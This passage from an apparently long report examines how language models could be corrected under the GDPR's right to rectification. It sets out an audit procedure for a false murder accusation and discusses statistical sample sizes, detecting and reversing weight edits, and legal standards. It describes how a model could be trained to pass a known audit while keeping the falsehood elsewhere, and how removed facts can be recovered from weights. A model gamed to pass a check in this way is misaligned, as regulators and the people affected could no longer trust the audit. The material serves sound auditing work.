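It is also unclear whether documents that state the truth would have the same effect. *What happens when you train models on false facts* provides the best evidence. It used probes to measure the gap between the average probabilities assigned to true and false statements. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the gap was 0.88 before training and shrank by an average of 0.15 after training on false documents. Training on factually neutral conversations, or on truthful answers from an assistant, left it almost unchanged, which is encouraging for correcting false beliefs. But training on mathematics shrank the gap by 0.13, so falsehood can't be the only cause. The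 test also used only 40 statements.

The experiment most relevant to correcting a false belief would train a model on thousands of synthetic documents about one true fact. Those documents could still contain invented names and details, which might teach the model to accept things that don't exist.

### From one request to thousands

These side effects are a weak reason to refuse a single request. The company can test the edited model before releasing it, discard an edit that does damage, and try again with other settings or another method. Hamburg's data protection authority was probably too pessimistic about adjusting particular weights.

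The authority's concern is more serious when requests accumulate. A company that received 4,700 requests a month, a tenth of Google's number, would pass 10,000 corrections in just over two months and 30,000 in just over six. If it entered each correction separately in 25 languages, it would exceed the number of updates in WikiBigEdit within five months.

Each person has a right to rectification, so a company could hardly refuse the ten-thousandth request because it had already made as many edits as it safely could. The duty of accuracy also protects people whose data an edit damages, including those who never made a request. A provider therefore needs a method that stays safe over thousands of edits, and success on one edit is poor evidence of that.

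The CNIL allows periodic retraining, which leaves some room for this, and a retrieval store could supply the correct facts in the meantime. But in Thede and colleagues' tests, retrieval also became less accurate on reworded questions about earlier updates with each new round of updates, because the search returned more and more irrelevant entries.

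## What it would take to verify a correction

A company that has corrected a false statement in its model still has to show the person it was about, and perhaps a regulator, that the correction worked. With a traditional database, it could run every possible query and inspect the results. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, explain that this is impossible with a language model because users can type any text, small changes in wording can change the answer, and the model's output is partly random. Anyone checking a correction can therefore only test a sample.

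Regulators have no standard way to verify that a model has unlearned something, according to *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the rights to rectification and erasure work in machine learning. The survey also says that auditors must examine the model itself as well as its training data, because models don't memorise all of that data and can generate content that wasn't in it. But an auditor could build a procedure from tests that researchers already use.

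### A procedure for a false accusation

If OpenAI had changed a model's weights to remove the murder story about the man in Norway, an auditor would want to know which of the four grades of removal the change had reached: the system no longer states the falsehood (grade 1), it states the truth instead (grade 2), the falsehood no longer affects its reasoning (grade 3), or nobody can recover the falsehood from the weights (grade 4).

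1. **State the claim and its variants.** The auditor splits the story into its separate claims, such as the killings and the prison sentence, and adds weaker versions such as "police investigated him" and other invented crimes. The list also needs the acceptable answers, including "I have no information about this person". It defines what grades 1 and 2 mean in his case.
2. **Fix the version and settings.** The auditor records a checksum of the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and whether search is on. Testing the whole product can establish grade 1. The other grades require a separate run with search and filters off.
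3. **Sample questions.** These should include direct questions, requests for a biography, reversed questions, misspelled names and several languages. For grades 1 and 2, the mixture should resemble what users really ask. It should also include people with the same name. Binns and Edwards mention a lawsuit over a chatbot that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert who shared his name.
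4. **Score the answers.** Each answer goes into one of four categories: the old accusation, a new falsehood, the truth, or an admission of ignorance. Grade 1 only requires that the old accusation be absent, while grade 2 also rules out new falsehoods.
5. **Test consequences and challenges.** The auditor asks whether the man would make a good football coach or tenant, and asks the same about invented people with similar names. If the model recommends him less often, it has not reached grade 3. In other conversations, a user insists that he was convicted.
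6. **Inspect the internals.** Using probes and the Jacobian lens, the auditor looks for the accusation in the activations while the model gives harmless answers. Finding it would count against grades 3 and 4.
7. **Compress and fine-tune the model, then test again.** The auditor rounds the weights to four bits, fine-tunes a copy on unrelated text, and repeats the questions. If the story returns, the model has not reached grade 4.
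8. **Check unrelated facts.** This step doesn't belong to any grade, but it protects other people. The auditor tests facts about namesakes, general ability and the model's judgment of documents.
9. **Retest each release.** Any grade applies only to the version that the auditor tested.

The auditor should also ask the uncorrected model the same questions. If that model produced the murder story in only one chat in 1,000, it would have a 74% chance of giving 300 answers in a row without it. Getting 300 such answers after the correction would then be poor evidence that anything had changed. noyb's complaint reproduced a single answer, so we don't know how often the uncorrected model produced the story.

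A test of rectification also has to count refusals. A refusal would be a success for the man in Norway but a failure for Schrems. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the original model declined to answer 50% of the time and the fine-tuned model 20%. They scored only the questions that got an answer, which suited their purpose.

### How many questions are enough

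If a model gives a false answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Clean answers, with no false ones | Upper bound on the error rate | False answers still possible per million questions |
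|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model could therefore answer all 30,000 questions correctly and still make 100 false accusations in a million relevant conversations. The test is still practical to run, because at 500 tokens per answer it would produce 15 million tokens, fewer than Slocum and colleagues generated to implant a single claim.

One false answer among $n$ raises the upper bound on the rate of false answers from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so an auditor who finds one in 300 can only say that the rate is probably below 1.6%. If another language model scores the answers and misses a tenth of the accusations, the bound after 300 apparently clean answers is 1.1% instead of 1%. The auditor can measure the scorer's miss rate by planting known accusations among the answers.

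The answers must also be independent. Suppose an auditor asks 30 questions ten times each, and each question either always or never triggers the story. The 300 answers then contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10%.

More fundamentally, the calculation applies only to the kinds of question in the sample. Suppose 5% of users ask about the man in a way the auditor didn't think of, and a fifth of them get the murder story. The true error rate is then 1%. A test without such questions could still give 30,000 clean answers and an upper bound of 0.01%, which is wrong by a factor of 100. A larger sample of the same kinds of question would not reveal the mistake.

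An auditor can reduce this risk by testing each kind of question separately, but this requires many more answers. Bounding the error rate at 1% in each of 25 languages takes 300 clean answers per language, or 7,500 in total. Being 95% confident that all 25 bounds hold at once takes about 620 per language, or 15,500 in total.

Grade 3 is harder to measure because it requires comparing the model's answers about the real man with its answers about the invented men. If the model recommends about half of the invented men as coaches, 1,000 answers about them and 1,000 about the real man give a margin of error of about four percentage points on the difference. The story could still deprive him of one recommendation in 50 without anyone noticing. For grade 4, no random sample is adequate, because someone trying to extract the story will choose the questions most likely to work.

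### What each kind of access can establish

A person who has received a false answer can prove that the error exists with one saved chat, but proving that it is gone is much harder. If they ask by hand twenty times and the error never appears, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 14%, and they usually can't tell whether the answers came from the model, a filter or a web search. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that people who can only question a model may wrongly conclude that it holds nothing about them.

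| Who checks | What they can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The complainant, using the public product | That the system still states the falsehood | How often it does so, and whether the model has changed |
| An auditor who can send many queries to a fixed version | An error rate for the sampled questions, and signs of influence on advice | Whether a hidden filter or instruction is responsible, and whether the falsehood is recoverable |
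| An auditor with the old and new weights | How the model behaves without filters, after rounding and after fine-tuning, and whether known methods recover the falsehood | Whether a future method will recover it |

Some interfaces also report the probabilities of the next tokens. An auditor can then see, without collecting thousands of answers, that "murdered" has a probability of one in 100,000 after a particular opening. But the figure applies only to that word after that opening, and the model could generate the same story in other words.

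Developers can also test for memorisation by planting random pieces of information, called canaries, in the training data and checking whether the model later reveals them. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that only someone who controls training can use canaries. These tests also measure a model's general tendency to leak, which doesn't settle whether it still makes a particular claim about one man.

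Auditing also raises a legal problem. Article 11 of the GDPR covers companies that can't tell whose data they hold, and Grasshoff and colleagues doubt how far it allows a regulator to make a company attack its own model. An attack meant to help one person may expose data about others. They also warn that reading this argument broadly would give companies a dangerous loophole. The argument seems weak when a complainant has supplied their name and the false statement, because the auditor then has a specific claim to test. If the company does find memorised data, the CNIL wants it to give the person examples of the outputs.

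Verifying one model also doesn't verify the models built from it. Grasshoff and colleagues call such models "models in the dark" when their makers left too few records to trace them. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires a company that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, but the regulation has no comparable rule for rectification. An auditor could therefore approve a corrected model while thousands of uncorrected copies remained in use.

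### Finding traces of a correction

An auditor may want to check that a company really changed its model, and researchers have developed several ways to detect such changes.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from facts a model learned in pretraining. The classifier used the model's final activations and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, and needed only 126 example facts. Its F1 score, which falls both when it misses edits and when it raises false alarms, reached 98% for edits made with ROME. For the learned editor MEND, it fell as low as 54%, close to guessing. ROME makes the new answer unusually probable, while MEND also raises the probabilities of facts it was not meant to change. The researchers assumed they knew which editing method had been used, and they did not test corrections made by ordinary fine-tuning.

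In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the new answer from the edited weights without knowing the question. They took 600 weight matrices, each containing one edit, and trained another part of the model to output the inserted answer. On new edits made with the editing method ROME, this recovered the inserted answer 96% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B. An auditor could use this to confirm that a company had inserted the date of birth it claimed.

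Fine-tuning leaves a different kind of trace, in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares a model before and after training on a narrow subject. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these differences into words. When they added the differences to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text that resembled its fine-tuning documents, even in answer to unrelated requests.

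An AI agent given these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Of the 33 models in the study, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents. In a small model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the agent recognised technical cooking instructions and scored 3 out of 5.

The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data, a step Slocum and colleagues' recipe already includes. A company that corrected its model carefully might therefore leave little for an auditor to find, so the absence of a trace would not prove that the company had made no correction.

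### Why a change in the weights is not enough

A company could show a regulator its logs, two different checksums and a clear trace of an edit, and the model might still hold the old belief. Different checksums show only that the weights changed, and rounding a model's weights changes nearly all of them but usually very few of its answers. An edit can also change an answer while leaving the old one in the weights.

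Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found strong evidence of this for ROME and MEMIT. They trained one mask, a set of positions in the edited table of weights to set to zero, to undo 3,000 edits, and tested it on 1,700 others. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the table raised the share of unseen ROME edits for which the original answer was more probable than the new one from 0.2% to 82%.

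Across three models and both editing methods, the mask reversed 68 to 82% of unseen edits. The researchers had not trained it on those facts, so it could hardly have supplied the original answers, which must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit sends an exaggerated signal to later layers, which attend to it so strongly that the original fact no longer gets through. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on this mechanism.

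Youssef and colleagues reversed edits without training anything or seeing the original weights. A standard decomposition writes the edited table $W'$ as a sum of simple tables in order of size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

Each term is a column multiplied by a row, like the change that ROME makes. Because that change is large, it tends to end up in the first few terms. Dropping the first 15 terms brought back the original answer for 80% of edits in Llama 3 8B, and only 6% still gave the new one. The best recovery rates were 94% in GPT-2 XL and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. The tests mostly covered short facts, edited one at a time, but they show that someone who downloads a corrected model could often recover the old answer without knowing what the company had changed.

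Comparing a corrected model's weights with those of a model retrained from scratch doesn't prove whether the unwanted data is gone either. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, cites research showing that two models can end up with similar weights after training on entirely different data. Retraining on the same data can also produce different weights.

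Shrishak also criticises a common test called a membership inference attack, which is meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training data. If the attack succeeds only about half the time, as guessing would, researchers treat the deletion as successful. But such attacks may also fail on a well-made model that was trained on the text. The test makes no sense for a confabulation, because there is no training text to look for.

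### How testing can backfire

A company that knew the auditor's 300 questions could pass the test by teaching its model harmless answers to all of them, while leaving the story intact everywhere else. Sutradhar and Roger faced a milder form of this problem, because their penalty for mentioning the tag trained the model directly on their main measure of belief. They also evaluated the model on different kinds of questions, but still did not fully trust the scores.

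The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without an error. A company that makes ten useless adjustments, with a new test of 300 questions after each, has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore draw new questions after the company has finished its work, include types of question the company has not seen, and count every failed attempt.

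Keeping the questions for later releases also risks a leak. A good test set for the man in Norway would contain his name next to an accusation of murder in hundreds of wordings and many languages. If it leaked, it would spread the story he wanted removed, and a future model might train on it. Deleting the test set would prevent this but make the next model harder to check.

An auditor could store the questions with blanks in place of the name and details, encrypt the missing information and store it separately, and combine the two only during a test. After scoring, the auditor could delete the answers and keep the counts. When people supply extra information to identify themselves, the CNIL's guidance allows companies to use it only to handle those people's rights requests, so a company should not add his case to a general benchmark. He should have a say in whether the company keeps the questions,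 since he bears the risk either way.

Releasing both versions of a model creates a similar risk. Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may work out what the company removed, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed the deleted data. The activation traces left by fine-tuning could also reveal what was removed. If a company trained its model on thousands of documents denying the murders, someone with both sets of weights might get the model to write similar documents.

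### What standard the law could adopt

The GDPR requires companies to show that they comply with its principles, including accuracy, but sets no error rate for language models. The CNIL refers to "robust" filters and the EDPB to an "insignificant" likelihood, but neither term specifies how many clean answers an auditor should collect.

The weakest plausible standard would require a company only to take reasonable steps to correct the error. Binns and Edwards argue that if nobody can satisfy every request without badly damaging the model, regulators should weigh the severity of the error against the burden of fixing it. They cite a proposal to accept approximate unlearning where complete and verifiable deletion is impossible. They also suggest a public duty to take reasonable care against releasing models that generate falsehoods, which would protect people who never complain. This standard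 accounts for the energy that retraining uses and the model's value to everyone else. But a company could meet it with an edit that doesn't work, as long as the attempt was reasonable.

Shrishak recommends that companies log and document changes to their models so that they can fulfil later requests. A regulator could then see what the company did and when, and whether a later release reused the correction, but the log would not show whether the correction worked.

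Some scholars want a stricter rule. Juliussen and two colleagues, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. The CNIL disagrees where the cost is disproportionate. A formal standard could allow cheaper methods if they came provably close to retraining. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) gives a definition of this kind, adapted from research on privacy:

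$$\Pr[M_u \in B] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_r \in B] + \delta$$

Here $M_u$ is the model after unlearning, $M_r$ is a model retrained without the data, and $B$ is any set of possible models. The inequality must also hold with $M_u$ and $M_r$ exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.001, and retraining would produce a model with a particular fault 1% of the time, then unlearning can produce one with that fault at most about 1.2% of the time.

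This would be an excellent standard for deleting a medical record from a training set but a poor one for removing a confabulation, which may remain even after full retraining.

Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate whom ChatGPT had described as dead, made the strictest demand. According to Binns and Edwards, OpenAI responded to his erasure request with what seemed to be a filter on his name, and he then demanded that it delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely. American regulators have ordered companies to delete models in several consumer cases, so there is some precedent. Deleting the models would certainly remove the falsehood from OpenAI's own copy, but it would also deprive all other users of them.

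A limit on the error rate is a better basis for rectification because the person cares about how often the system says something false about them. The right limit depends on how much harm each false answer does and how many people ask. If 200 people a year ask about a private citizen, an error rate of 1% produces two false accusations of murder a year, perhaps to an employer or a neighbour. A rate of one in 10,000 produces one every 50 years. If people ask a million questions a year about a politician, the lower rate still produces 100 errors a year, which may be tolerable for a wrong birth date but not for an invented conviction.

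A regulator could therefore decide how many false answers of a given seriousness are acceptable in a year, and use that number to work out the maximum error rate and the sample size needed to test it. The company would have to stay within the limit on new questions, both in its product and in the model without filters, and repeat the test for each release. A company could still pass by making its model refuse to discuss anyone, so the standard would also need a minimum share of correct answers in cases like Schrems's, where the person is entitled to have the truth stated.
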